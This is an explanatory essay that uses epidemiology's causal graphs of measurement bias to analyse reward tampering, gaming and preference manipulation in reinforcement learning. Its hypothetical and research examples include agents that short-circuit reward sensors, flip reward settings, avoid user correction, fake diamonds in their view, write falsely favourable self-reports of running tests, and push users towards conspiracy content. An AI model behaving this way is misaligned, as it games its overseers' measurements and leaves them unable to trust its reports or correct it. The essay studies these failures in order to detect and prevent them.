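# Reward tampering as measurement bias: what causal graphs from epidemiology say about corrupted rewards and feedback

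## What are reward tampering and measurement bias, and how are they alike?

Reward tampering is a possible failure in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The designers choose the reward to represent success at a task. Tampering happens when the agent's behaviour interferes with how the reward is produced, so that the reward rises while the task goes undone. Measurement bias is an older topic in epidemiology, the study of the causes and spread of disease in populations. It arises when the way researchers record a treatment or an outcome distorts the apparent link between the two.

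Reward tampering and measurement bias have much the same structure. Epidemiologists have worked out which recording errors only make a result less clear and which can produce a result where there is no real effect, and they know something about what extra data they need to correct these errors. Reward designers face the same questions but have studied them for less time, so this work could be useful to them.

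Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, imagine a study of whether statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, damage the liver. Physicians already suspect that they do, so they watch patients on statins more closely and detect more of their liver problems. In an invented example, statins don't harm the liver, and 100 of 1,000 patients on statins and 100 of 1,000 patients not on them develop a mild liver problem. If physicians find 90 of the cases among the statin users and 50 among the others, the records will show liver problems in 9% of the first group and 5% of the second, even though the true rate is 10% in both.

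*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from AI in which a robot's job is to keep a house clean. The robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. A robot that maximises the reward it receives will stay in the shower, and the house will stay dirty. Like the statin study, this example is hypothetical. In both, people use a measurement to learn about the state of something else, the liver in one case and the floor in the other. The statin or the robot's behaviour, which they want to assess, also affects the measurement by a route that bypasses the liver or the floor.

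### Causal graphs

Epidemiologists draw side routes of this kind with causal graphs. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) sets out the conventions. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable directly affects the second for at least one individual. A missing arrow is the stronger claim, since it means there is no direct effect for any individual. The arrows never form a loop, because no variable can cause itself. Any common cause of two variables in the graph must also be in the graph.

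A path is a route between two variables that follows arrows in either direction and visits no variable twice. If all the arrows point the same way along the route, the path is causal, or directed. Otherwise it is noncausal. The distinction matters because both kinds of path can produce a statistical association between the variables, meaning that knowing one helps predict the other.

Aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by making blood platelets less likely to clump, which gives the graph aspirin → platelet clumping → heart disease. This path is open, so aspirin use predicts heart disease. But if an investigator looks only at people with little platelet clumping, knowing who took aspirin no longer helps predict who gets heart disease, because holding the middle variable fixed blocks the path. Holding a common cause fixed also blocks a path. Smoking leads people to carry lighters and causes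 lung cancer (lighter ← smoking → cancer), so lighters predict cancer without causing it, but the association disappears among nonsmokers.

A collider does the opposite, blocking a path unless we select on it or on one of its effects. Suppose a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease (variant → heart disease ← smoking). Heart disease is a collider on this path because two arrowheads meet there. In the general population, the variant doesn't predict who smokes. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to be smokers, because something else must have caused their disease. Selecting on heart disease opens the path between the variant and smoking, and this is how selection bias arises.

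The basic graph for a mismeasured outcome has four nodes:

A → Y → Y* ← U_Y

Here A is the exposure or treatment (taking a statin), Y is the true outcome (liver toxicity), and Y* is the recorded outcome. U_Y, which Hernán and Cole call the measurement error, stands for everything other than Y that determines Y*, such as typing errors, the quality of the laboratory and the diligence of the physician.

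The only path from A to Y* goes through Y, so among patients whose livers are in the same true condition, statin use should be unrelated to what the physician records. If the prescription makes the physician look harder for toxicity, the graph needs an arrow from A to U_Y. This creates a new path, A → U_Y → Y*, and holding Y fixed does not block it. Statin use and recorded toxicity remain associated even if the drug does no harm and the graph has no arrow from A to Y.

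### Four types of measurement error

Researchers can mismeasure the exposure as well as the outcome, as when a chart lists a statin that the patient never took. So the full graph has a measured exposure A*, with its own error U_A, as well as Y* and U_Y. Hernán and Cole classify these errors by whether they share a cause and whether the error in one variable depends on the true value of the other. The errors are independent when f(U_Y, U_A) = f(U_Y) f(U_A), where f is a probability density. They are nondifferential when f(U_Y | A) = f(U_Y) and f(U_A | Y) = f(U_A).

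Independent nondifferential error satisfies all of these equations. One would expect this kind of error if the data on both statins and liver toxicity came from electronic medical records in which clerks made haphazard mistakes.

With dependent nondifferential error, the first equation fails and the other two hold. Suppose researchers collect data on both variables by telephone, long after the fact. A participant who remembers her medical history poorly will make errors in both answers. Her memory is a common cause of the two errors, though neither error depends on the true value of the other variable.

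The statin study with watchful physicians has independent differential error. The errors share no cause, but f(U_Y | A) differs from f(U_Y). The outcome can also affect the error in the recorded exposure, so that f(U_A | Y) differs from f(U_A). If the outcome is dementia and researchers ask participants which drugs they used to take, the disease makes their answers less accurate. Epidemiologists call this recall bias.

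Dependent differential error violates both kinds of condition. Hernán and Cole describe it only as a combination of the other settings. Their examples could be combined into one where physicians monitor statin users more closely and researchers then collect all the data by telephone from people whose memories vary in accuracy.

These terms vary between papers. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (Bulbulia, 2024) uses "dependent" for errors that Hernán and Cole would call differential, and "correlated" for errors with a shared cause. Hernán and Robins define the error as Y* − Y and call it nondifferential if its distribution is the same in treated and untreated people. That condition is too strict for a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of toxicity from 100 to 200 cases per 1,000, and physicians miss half the cases in each group. They miss 100 cases per 1,000 treated people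 and 50 per 1,000 untreated people, so the distribution of Y* − Y differs between the groups even though the physicians were equally careful in both. The condition f(Y* | Y, A) = f(Y* | Y), which follows from the basic graph, avoids this problem. It means that, given the true outcome, the recorded outcome doesn't depend on the exposure.

Measurement error causes bias, with one notable exception that Hernán and Cole allow. If the exposure has no effect and the errors are independent and nondifferential, the recorded data will show no association either. When there is a real effect, even independent and nondifferential errors distort it, often by making it look weaker. Hernán and Robins imagine an investigator who looks up at the sky to see whether pedestrians copy her, and a collaborator who fails to record half of those who do, so that a strong effect looks weaker than it is. When an exposure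 has more than two levels, the recorded trend can even run opposite to the true one if the average recorded exposure does not rise steadily with the true exposure. Worse, dependent or differential errors can make the measured variables associated even when the exposure has no effect.

Hernán and Cole warn that causal diagrams carry no quantitative information, so a graph can show the structure of a bias but not its size. The arrow from A to U_Y looks the same whether physicians order one extra blood test a decade for their statin patients or one a week, although a researcher could probably ignore the bias in the first case.

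### Reward tampering and its kinds

A reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent has seen so far. Standard theory assumes that the designers can attach a reward to every situation so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. They distinguish the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if its behaviour were judged correctly on the intended task.

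The reward process produces the observed reward. It usually includes a way to gather information about the world, such as a camera, and a reward function, the program or trained model that turns this information into a number. It may also include a way for people to update the reward function. Reward tampering occurs when the agent inappropriately influences this process, and there are two main kinds.

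Reward function tampering means changing the program or model that computes the reward. The 2021 paper illustrates it with a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. Two tiles hold the reward function's settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The settings start out wrong, so that rocks earn reward. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it corrects both settings. An agent that maximises observed reward will set both to +1 and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

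Under the formal definition, the designers assume that certain conditions will hold under which the implemented reward function will come to match the intended one, and the agent tampers if its influence makes some of those conditions fail. Tampering therefore also includes walking around the user to avoid correction in the grid world, and influencing the feedback from which people train a reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat this feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering.

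Input tampering corrupts the information that goes into the reward function but leaves the function itself unchanged. In another version of the grid world, the function counts the diamonds that appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a particular tile. In another hypothetical example from the paper, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. Some influence on the input is harmless. For example, designers expect a robot to change what its camera shows when it turns its head. Influence becomes tampering when the agent pushes the relation between the world and the input outside the range the designers intended, so identifying it requires some knowledge of their intentions.

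Everitt and colleagues exclude from reward tampering what they call gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with the reward process. The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues includes a real example, in which an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. It scored highly but lost every race. The game rewarded the wrong behaviour, and the agent altered neither the scoring nor the information behind it. The 2017 paper groups this boat, the shower robot and an agent that hijacks its reward channel under reward corruption, which covers any gap between true and observed reward. "Reward hacking" is a similarly broad term. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, uses it for cases where a misspecified objective allows a system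 to optimise that objective without doing the intended task.

The line between gaming and tampering is less clear than the definitions suggest. The 2021 paper describes input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a corrupted input fools the reward function. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) illustrates the problem with an AI system that fakes the evidence that a diamond is still in a vault. The same behaviour counts as gaming if the written reward is for the appearance of a diamond, and as input tampering if the written reward is for the diamond itself.

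### A dictionary between the fields

With the statin study and the shower robot next to each other, the parts line up as follows.

| Epidemiology | Symbol | Reinforcement learning | Statin study | Shower robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure or treatment | A | Policy | Taking a statin | Standing in the shower instead of cleaning |
| True outcome | Y | Intended reward | Liver toxicity | A correct score for the state of the house |
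| Measured outcome | Y* | Observed reward | Toxicity on the chart | The reward the robot receives |
| Measuring instrument | The step from Y to Y* | Reward process | Physicians, tests and records | The sensor and the software behind it |
| Measurement error | U_Y | Everything else that determines the observed reward | How closely the physician looks | Whether the sensor has short-circuited |

Both examples have an arrow from A to U_Y, because a prescription changes how closely the physician looks and a policy of standing in the shower shorts the sensor.

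This table is a synthesis. No published paper appears to present all of it for the rewards used to train agents, though several come close to parts of it. The first rows are the least controversial. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the expected reward of a policy π as E_π[Y] and estimates it as one would estimate the effect of an intervention. Hernán and Robins list "policy" among the words researchers use for a treatment, though they presumably mean public policy.

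Recent work on evaluating AI systems gives the best support for the rows on measurement. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, uses epidemiology's account of differential misclassification, which means differential error in yes-or-no variables. In the study, six language models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under six different prompts, and an automatic scorer marked each answer that made an unsupported claim. The prompts correspond to the exposure and the scorer to the instrument. In an audit of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with a reference rater on 266, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. There were so few answers per prompt that a test could not rule out equal false-positive rates. A comparison on 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence, because an apparent gap of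 9.3 percentage points between two prompts shrank to 2.3 points under the reference labels. The reference rater was itself a language model, so even here Y is a second measurement and not the truth.

Crayton also writes down how such errors enter a comparison. For a group j, let p_j be the true rate of positive cases, α_j the share of negatives that the scorer wrongly marks positive, and β_j the share of positives that it misses. The net error in that group is

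b_j = α_j(1 − p_j) − β_j p_j,

and the measured difference between groups a and c departs from the true difference by b_a − b_c. In the invented statin numbers nobody recorded a false case, the true rate was 10% in both groups, and physicians missed a tenth of the cases in one group and half in the other. The net errors are −0.01 and −0.05. Their difference, 0.04, is the whole of the recorded gap between 9% and 5%. Replace the two groups with two policies and the same subtraction gives the error in a comparison of their rewards.

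Other evaluation papers draw the same parallel with different groups. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats a change to an AI product as the treatment and a language model that judges the product's answers as the measuring instrument. If the judge is equally accurate before and after the change, its errors only rescale the measured effect, but if its accuracy differs, they can reverse the effect's sign. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares successive versions of AI agents and lists differential misclassification among the classical topics that "apply directly to judged evaluation". *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) warns of "surveillance bias", which closely resembles the statin pattern. Experts examine an AI system's output more closely in high-stakes cases and may overrule it more often for that reason alone.

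The star in variable names means different things in different papers. Hernán and Cole use it for the measured variable, as the table does. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues uses it for the intended reward. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), a machine-learning paper with a causal diagram in which outcome error depends on treatment, likewise uses it for the true outcome.

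The dictionary is also incomplete. It has no entry for the measured exposure A*, because designers can normally log what an agent did, so some of Hernán and Cole's classification is less relevant here. It also leaves out learning. Training changes a policy in response to the observed reward, including any errors in it, whereas a statin stays the same drug whatever physicians write in the chart.

The arrow from A to U_Y also covers behaviour other than tampering. The racing boat's circling affected its score by a route other than success in the race, so the error in the score was differential in epidemiological terms, but Everitt and colleagues would call the behaviour gaming rather than tampering. To distinguish tampering from the other behaviour the arrow covers, one has to know which part of the reward process the agent affected.

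## Which kinds of tampering match which kinds of measurement error?

Sensor noise is the easiest failure to classify. Suppose a cleaning robot's camera misreads one floor tile in twenty at random. The misreadings affect the reward, so they belong in U_Y, but the robot's behaviour doesn't affect them, so the graph needs no arrow from A to U_Y. The error is nondifferential, like random typing errors in medical records. This assumes the camera is equally unreliable everywhere. If it misreads more tiles in dim rooms, a policy of spending more time in those rooms changes the error and the graph needs the arrow, although most people wouldn't call that tampering.

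Tampering always creates a path from A to Y* that bypasses the true outcome, and the kinds of tampering differ in what lies on that path. In input tampering, the path runs through the sensor or the record (A → sensor → Y*). Everitt and colleagues compare the fake diamonds in their second grid world to small pictures taped over parts of the camera lens. The pictures move with the agent, so it earns the most reward by filling its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. A medical counterpart would be a drug that reacts with the chemicals in a blood test and makes the result normal whatever the state of the liver.

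Reward function tampering changes the rule for scoring what the sensor records, but not the sensor itself (A → reward parameters → Y*). One of the paper's examples is based on a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could potentially use it to set its own score. Physicians would have the same problem if prescribing a statin somehow led the laboratory to raise its threshold for a toxic enzyme level.

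Feedback tampering takes longer because the agent's behaviour affects the feedback, which affects a later version of the reward function, which computes the later rewards (A → feedback → later reward function → later Y*). *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm meant to ask a user for a secret password. It has a reason to tell the user the password, because it indirectly earns reward when the user enters the right one. In medicine, a misleading first appointment might leave a physician with a mistaken idea of what liver damage looks like, and that idea would affect every later appointment. The errors at those appointments share a cause, so they are dependent, and averaging over many appointments won't remove the mistake. Hernán and Cole's diagrams leave out variables that change over time, so applying "dependent" to a series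 of rewards extends their definition.

Presentation can also sway a grader (A → presentation → grader's judgement → Y*). Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a person who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar graph for learned reward models, in which a response's length or style affects the predicted reward but not the true one. Epidemiologists face the same problem with unblinded assessors, who know which patients received the treatment and judge them differently. The usual remedy is to hide the treatment from the assessor, but this works less well here because, as Ward and colleagues point out, people have to observe behaviour before they can evaluate it. Even if a designer hides which model wrote a summary, the grader still has to read it.

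### An agent that reports on itself

The measured exposure A* matters again when the grader reads the agent's own account instead of a log of its actions. For example, a coding agent might end each job with a short report saying that it ran the tests and that the program works. The grader then gets its measurements of both what the agent did (A*) and how it turned out (Y*) from the same report.

Medical studies have the same difficulty when one person reports both the exposure and the outcome. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* works through a study in which parents reported both.

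Dependent nondifferential error can create an association where none exists. Suppose the coding agent does 200 jobs and runs the tests on half of them, and that testing makes no difference, so half the jobs succeed either way. On 100 jobs picked at random, the report is accurate. On the other 100, it lists the job as tested and successful, whatever happened. The reports will then show 150 tested jobs, of which 125 succeeded (83%), and 50 untested jobs, of which 25 succeeded (50%), so testing appears to help a great deal. The errors are dependent because they occur in the same reports, and nondifferential because neither depends on the true value of the other variable.

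If an agent's reward depends on its report, its exaggeration probably isn't random. The policy determines both how the agent does the job and how it writes the report. If the report is more favorable when the agent has skipped the tests or the program doesn't work, the error is differential as well as dependent.

The *Roadmap* concludes that, in its example, adjusting for the measured confounders rules out bias from dependent error. That adjustment may not work when designers compare two policies, because the policy itself is the shared cause of the errors, and holding it fixed would leave nothing to compare. Reading the log is better because it removes the error in A*, but the error in Y* remains if the grader still relies on the agent's report of the result.

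The table lists all the matches. They are inferences from the two fields' definitions, and most of the medical counterparts are hypothetical.

| Failure | Route to the observed reward | Type of error | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | U_Y → Y*, with no arrow from A | Nondifferential | A clerk's haphazard typing mistakes |
| Input tampering | A → sensor or record → Y* | Differential | A drug that interferes with the blood test |
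| Reward function tampering | A → reward parameters → Y* | Differential | A prescription that changes the cut-off for toxicity |
| Feedback tampering | A → feedback → later reward function → later Y* | Differential, and dependent over time | A first appointment that misleads the physician at all later ones |
| Grader swayed by presentation | A → presentation → judgement → Y* | Differential | An unblinded assessor |
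| Grader who relies on the agent's account | A → account → A* and Y* | Dependent, and usually differential | A parent who reports both exposure and outcome |
| Gaming | A → state of the world → Y*, bypassing Y | Differential | A drug that improves a blood marker and leaves the disease alone |
| Changing what a person wants | A → the person's standards → Y* and perhaps Y | Depends on whose standards define Y | A treatment that changes what patients count as good health |

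### Rocks and diamonds

The first grid world of Everitt and colleagues is small enough to check reward function tampering by hand. The observed reward at time t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area),

where the two Θs are the settings that the agent can flip. The intended reward has the same form with the settings fixed at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, the reverse of their starting values. The next table gives the reward per time step for three policies, once the objects are in the goal area.

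| What the agent does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and delivers a diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers a rock | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoids the user, steps once on the diamond tile and delivers one of each | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the observed rewards could not tell the diamond from the rock, and would rank the policy that flips a setting above both. An ordinary reward maximiser also settles on that policy.

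Everitt and colleagues analyse this world with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are the quantities that it maximises, called utilities, and round nodes are everything else. Dotted arrows into a decision mark the information available when the agent makes it. In this world the first action A_1 affects both the next state of the grid, S_2, and the next settings, Θ_2. The reward R_2 depends on both, so there are two routes to it:

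A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

The designers want the agent to earn its reward by the first route, moving objects around. The second route means that the agent may have an incentive to tamper.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general test. Whatever numbers are attached to the diagram, an agent can have what they call an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. They prove that, for diagrams with one decision, no test that uses only the graph can do better, because whenever such a path exists, some numbers produce the incentive. Choosing a whole policy counts as one decision, so the result also applies to agents that choose one.

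The newer test requires both halves of the path, from the agent's behaviour to the variable and from the variable to the reward. The earlier *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) mainly considered whether control over a variable would be valuable, even if the agent had no means of influencing it. Ordinary sensor noise passes this older test because a robot would get more reward if it could choose its camera's mistakes. The noise fails the newer test because no arrow leads to it from the robot's behaviour.

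However, a path shows only that an agent may have an incentive to tamper. An arrow means that one variable may depend on another, but the dependence may be absent, or the agent may gain nothing by exploiting it. For example, an agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. An agent that navigates with the same camera that feeds its reward function also loses useful information when it covers the lens, which weakens its incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams only to rule out incentives.

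Epidemiologists use the path A → U_Y → Y* to find out whether an estimate is wrong, and Everitt and colleagues use much the same path to find out whether an agent could gain by making it wrong. If the agent maximises Y*, one arrow from A to U_Y is enough for both conclusions, since it makes the error differential and completes a path to the utility. But an action can bias a measurement without any incentive to do so. A physician's extra attention to patients on a statin biases the study, even though a statin has no incentives. Similarly, an agent's behaviour can bias a score that designers use only in a final evaluation and never in training, though the agent gains nothing from it. The error can also be associated with behaviour when there is no causal path from behaviour to error. If dim light both keeps a robot in its dock and blurs its camera, the error will vary with the robot's behaviour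 even though the behaviour doesn't affect the camera.

An agent's incentives also don't show whether a particular interference was the reason for its action or a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention that can be tested from behaviour. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

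By this definition, the agent in the grid world intends to change the diamond setting, because it would skip the tile if the setting were going to be +1 anyway. A robot that knocks its camera askew while cleaning under a shelf, and would have cleaned there in any case, is more like Bob with the car. The distinction makes no difference when comparing policies by their rewards, since the camera is askew either way, but it does matter for predicting what the agent will do next.

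### Gaming and tampering look alike

The racing boat produced differential error without tampering. The reason is that the basic graph from epidemiology doesn't quite fit reinforcement learning. In a liver study, the true outcome causes the measured one, because a damaged liver changes the blood that the laboratory tests. The intended reward causes nothing, since it is usually a number that nobody computes. Both rewards depend on the state of the world, S, so a more accurate graph has an arrow from A to S and then

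Y ← S → Y*

The simpler arrow from Y to Y* is adequate if the reward function is right, because the state then affects both rewards in the same way. If the reward function is wrong, some features of the state, such as the boat's repeated hits on the same targets, raise the observed reward but not the intended one. The agent can then increase its observed reward through A → S → Y* without interfering with the machinery that computes it.

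Reward models trained on human preferences have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people have made, while optimisation still concentrates on responses where its error is large and positive. The error changes because the policy produces different responses, even though the reward model's parameters stay the same.

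We can separate gaming from tampering by dividing U_Y into parts. Everitt and colleagues already have nodes for two of these parts, the settings of the reward function (Θ) and the relation between the world and the reward function's input (Θ^O). Tampering goes through one of these nodes, while gaming goes only through S.

This suggests an intervention in which we keep the agent's behaviour as it was, hold Θ and Θ^O at reference values, and compute the reward again. If the undeserved reward disappears, it came from tampering. *Agent Incentives* provides the mathematics for this, using an example in which a recommender system's posts affect a user's opinions, and both affect how much the user clicks. Everitt and colleagues define the number of clicks that default posts would get from a user whose opinions other posts had already shaped, which isolates the effect that goes through opinions.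 Holding Θ and Θ^O fixed instead removes the effects that go through the reward process and leaves all the others.

The boat never altered the scoring rule, so holding the rule fixed leaves its score unchanged, and the high score counts as gaming. In the grid world, the agent that flipped the diamond setting and delivered one rock and one diamond received a reward of 2. With the settings held at their starting values, the rock is worth +1 and the diamond −1, so the reward falls to 0 and the behavior counts as tampering.

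The agent that walks around the user and delivers a rock is a harder case. It never touched the settings, so it still gets 1 when they are held at their starting values, and the test classifies this as gaming. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering because the agent avoided a correction that the designers were relying on. The test agrees with them only if we hold the settings at the values they would have had after a visit to the user, which makes the rock worth −1. The result therefore depends on the reference values, and choosing those requires knowing what the designers assumed would happen. Everitt and colleagues accept this, and say that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard model of a task without specifying which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers intended.

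Input tampering raises a similar problem. An agent that holds a picture in front of its camera changes how the camera's image relates to the actual diamonds, but the camera still works normally, showing whatever is in front of it. One can draw the node Θ^O only after deciding that diamonds are what matters.

The distinction is still useful to a designer, because a better reward function can fix gaming but does little to stop an agent that can overwrite the function or feed it false information.

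### When the agent changes what people want

In all these cases the intended reward stays the same and the agent affects only its measurement. Some agents learn what to aim for while they act, so their behaviour can affect the aim itself. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. A child who aims to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who aims to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one.

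A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers a fact about its environment. For example, a child might learn which career to pursue by asking one parent. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, the process is uninfluenceable, because it makes no difference which one the child asks. A process is riggable if the agent's choices can change which aim it expects to learn. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child in effect decides its career by choosing which parent to ask.

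Some processes fall between the two because they are unriggable but can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it will earn reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the agent's aim will be a win for white, so swapping doesn't change the aim on average. But the agent should swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

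Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, suggested a link to epidemiology in a comment on a forum post, Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. His guess was that an uninfluenceable process is one where the agent's decision has no individual treatment effect on the reward function, meaning no effect in any single case. The weaker property would correspond to no average treatment effect. (Carey wrote "riggability" for the weaker property, but the sense requires unriggability.)

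The chess example fits this reading well. Whichever way the coin lands, the swap reverses the agent's aim, and the reversals cancel out on average. A drug that cured some patients and made an equal number of healthy people ill would also have an average effect of zero, and a trial that compared only the rates of illness would not detect the harm. Similarly, the chess agent would pass a check on whether it shifts its learned aims on average.

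Armstrong and colleagues also ran the career example as a small grid world, with a penalty of 0.1 per turn. They compared an ordinary learner with one that uses the aim it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whose answer they took as correct. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the ordinary learner avoided asking either. It went for the money with its aim still formally undecided. By its own measure, its reward was 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The other learner got 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. Its reward was 5.2 by its own measure, but its true reward was 2.45.

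Those true rewards depend on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as right. If they had chosen the father, the learner that asked him would have had no error. Influence on the learning process is ordinary differential error only once someone has fixed the standard, because without a standard there is no Y to compare with Y*. Fixing it in advance also means giving up the option to modify the learning process while the agent is running, which many designers will want to keep. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify in this way is almost certainly riggable.

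With real people, the standard is even harder to fix. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of evaluating things can change. It uses the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects the person's evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will therefore always show him conspiracy theories.

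Whether these ratings contain any error depends on which of Bob's standards we use. By his original standards the content is always worth −100, so each later rating is 200 points too high and the error is differential, but by his new standards the later ratings are correct. The path from A now goes through Bob's standards, which determine both the true outcome and the measurement, and we can't tell from the data which standards to use.

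Defining Y by what the person wanted before the system came along creates problems of its own, as Carroll and colleagues show. A therapy chatbot that learns its aim from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may go on encouraging them even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Y could instead be defined by what the person would have wanted had the system done nothing, which plays the part of an untreated control group. But people don't always develop well when left alone, and under this standard a tutor or therapist gets no credit for improving on the natural course. The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be of much use.

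The case is easier if Bob's rating rose only because the system had told him something false. One could then say that his preferences hadn't changed and that the false belief had distorted his report, which is measurement error in the usual sense. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to treat a change of belief as a change in what someone wants. They add that current methods for learning rewards from people don't separate the two, and they doubt that a person has a single true reward function for such methods to find.

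They also retell Bob's story as one about an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired user into a more energetic state. The two stories have the same mathematical structure, including the same causal graph, but many people who object to what happens to Bob would welcome the trainer. Whatever makes one of the stories tampering must therefore come from outside the graph.

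## Why is error the agent can influence worse than random error?

A causal graph can't show how large a bias is, but for a reward that is simply pass or fail, a little algebra can. Suppose an agent does a series of tasks and a checker passes or fails each one. The checker's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true successes that it passes. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of true failures that it fails. If policy a truly succeeds on a proportion p_a of tasks, the checker rightly passes Se_a p_a of all the tasks and wrongly passes (1 − Sp_a)(1 − p_a). Together these make up the observed success rate:

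q_a = (1 − Sp_a) + (Se_a + Sp_a − 1) p_a

The subscripts on Se and Sp allow the checker to be more accurate for one policy than for another. If it is equally accurate for policies a and b, the 1 − Sp terms cancel and the observed gap is

q_a − q_b = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_a − p_b) = J (p_a − p_b).

J is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. When J is between 0 and 1, the errors shrink the gap between the policies' expected scores, but the better policy still has the higher one. A designer who only wants to know which policy is better therefore needs to know only that J is above 0.

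This stops being true when a policy can change the checker's error rates. In this invented example, an honest policy succeeds on 70% of tasks, and the checker has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. A tampering policy succeeds on 40%, but it raises the checker's sensitivity to 0.95 and lowers its specificity to 0.40. The last column shows the score the tampering policy would have got without changing the error rates.

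| Per 100 tasks | Honest policy | Tampering policy | Tampering policy at the honest error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Successes that the checker passes | 63 | 38 | 36 |
| Failures that the checker passes | 3 | 36 | 6 |
| Observed success rate | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

The worse policy now scores higher because tampering adds 32 passes, 30 of which are failures that the checker should have caught. J is above 0 for both policies (0.80 for the honest one and 0.35 for the tampering one), but the guarantee doesn't apply because it requires both policies to have the same error rates.

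Collecting more data makes up for random error, but not for error the agent can influence. If the checker's error rates are the same for both policies, a designer needs about 1.6 times as many tasks as with a perfect checker to tell them apart with the same confidence. With tampering, the false lead of 0.08 could easily be chance after 100 tasks per policy. After 1,000 tasks per policy, it is almost four standard errors, so the designer will be confident in the wrong conclusion.

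Tampering also lets an agent raise its score without getting better at the task. When the error rates are fixed and J is above 0, a policy can raise its expected score only by succeeding more often, and that score can never exceed 0.90, the checker's sensitivity. A policy that makes the checker pass everything scores 1.00 even if it completes no tasks. Policies that fail more often also gain more from having failures passed. If a policy makes the checker wrongly pass another 10% of failures, its score rises by 0.10 × (1 − p_a), which is 0.06 for the policy that succeeds 40% of the time and 0.03 for the one that succeeds 70%.

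### Training on noisy rewards

Much of the evidence on how such errors affect training comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes several answers to each question, a program or another model checks them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, start from the same formula for the observed success rate and derive how the share of bad answers to a question, b, changes during training:

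db/dt = −η (J/σ) b² (1 − b)²

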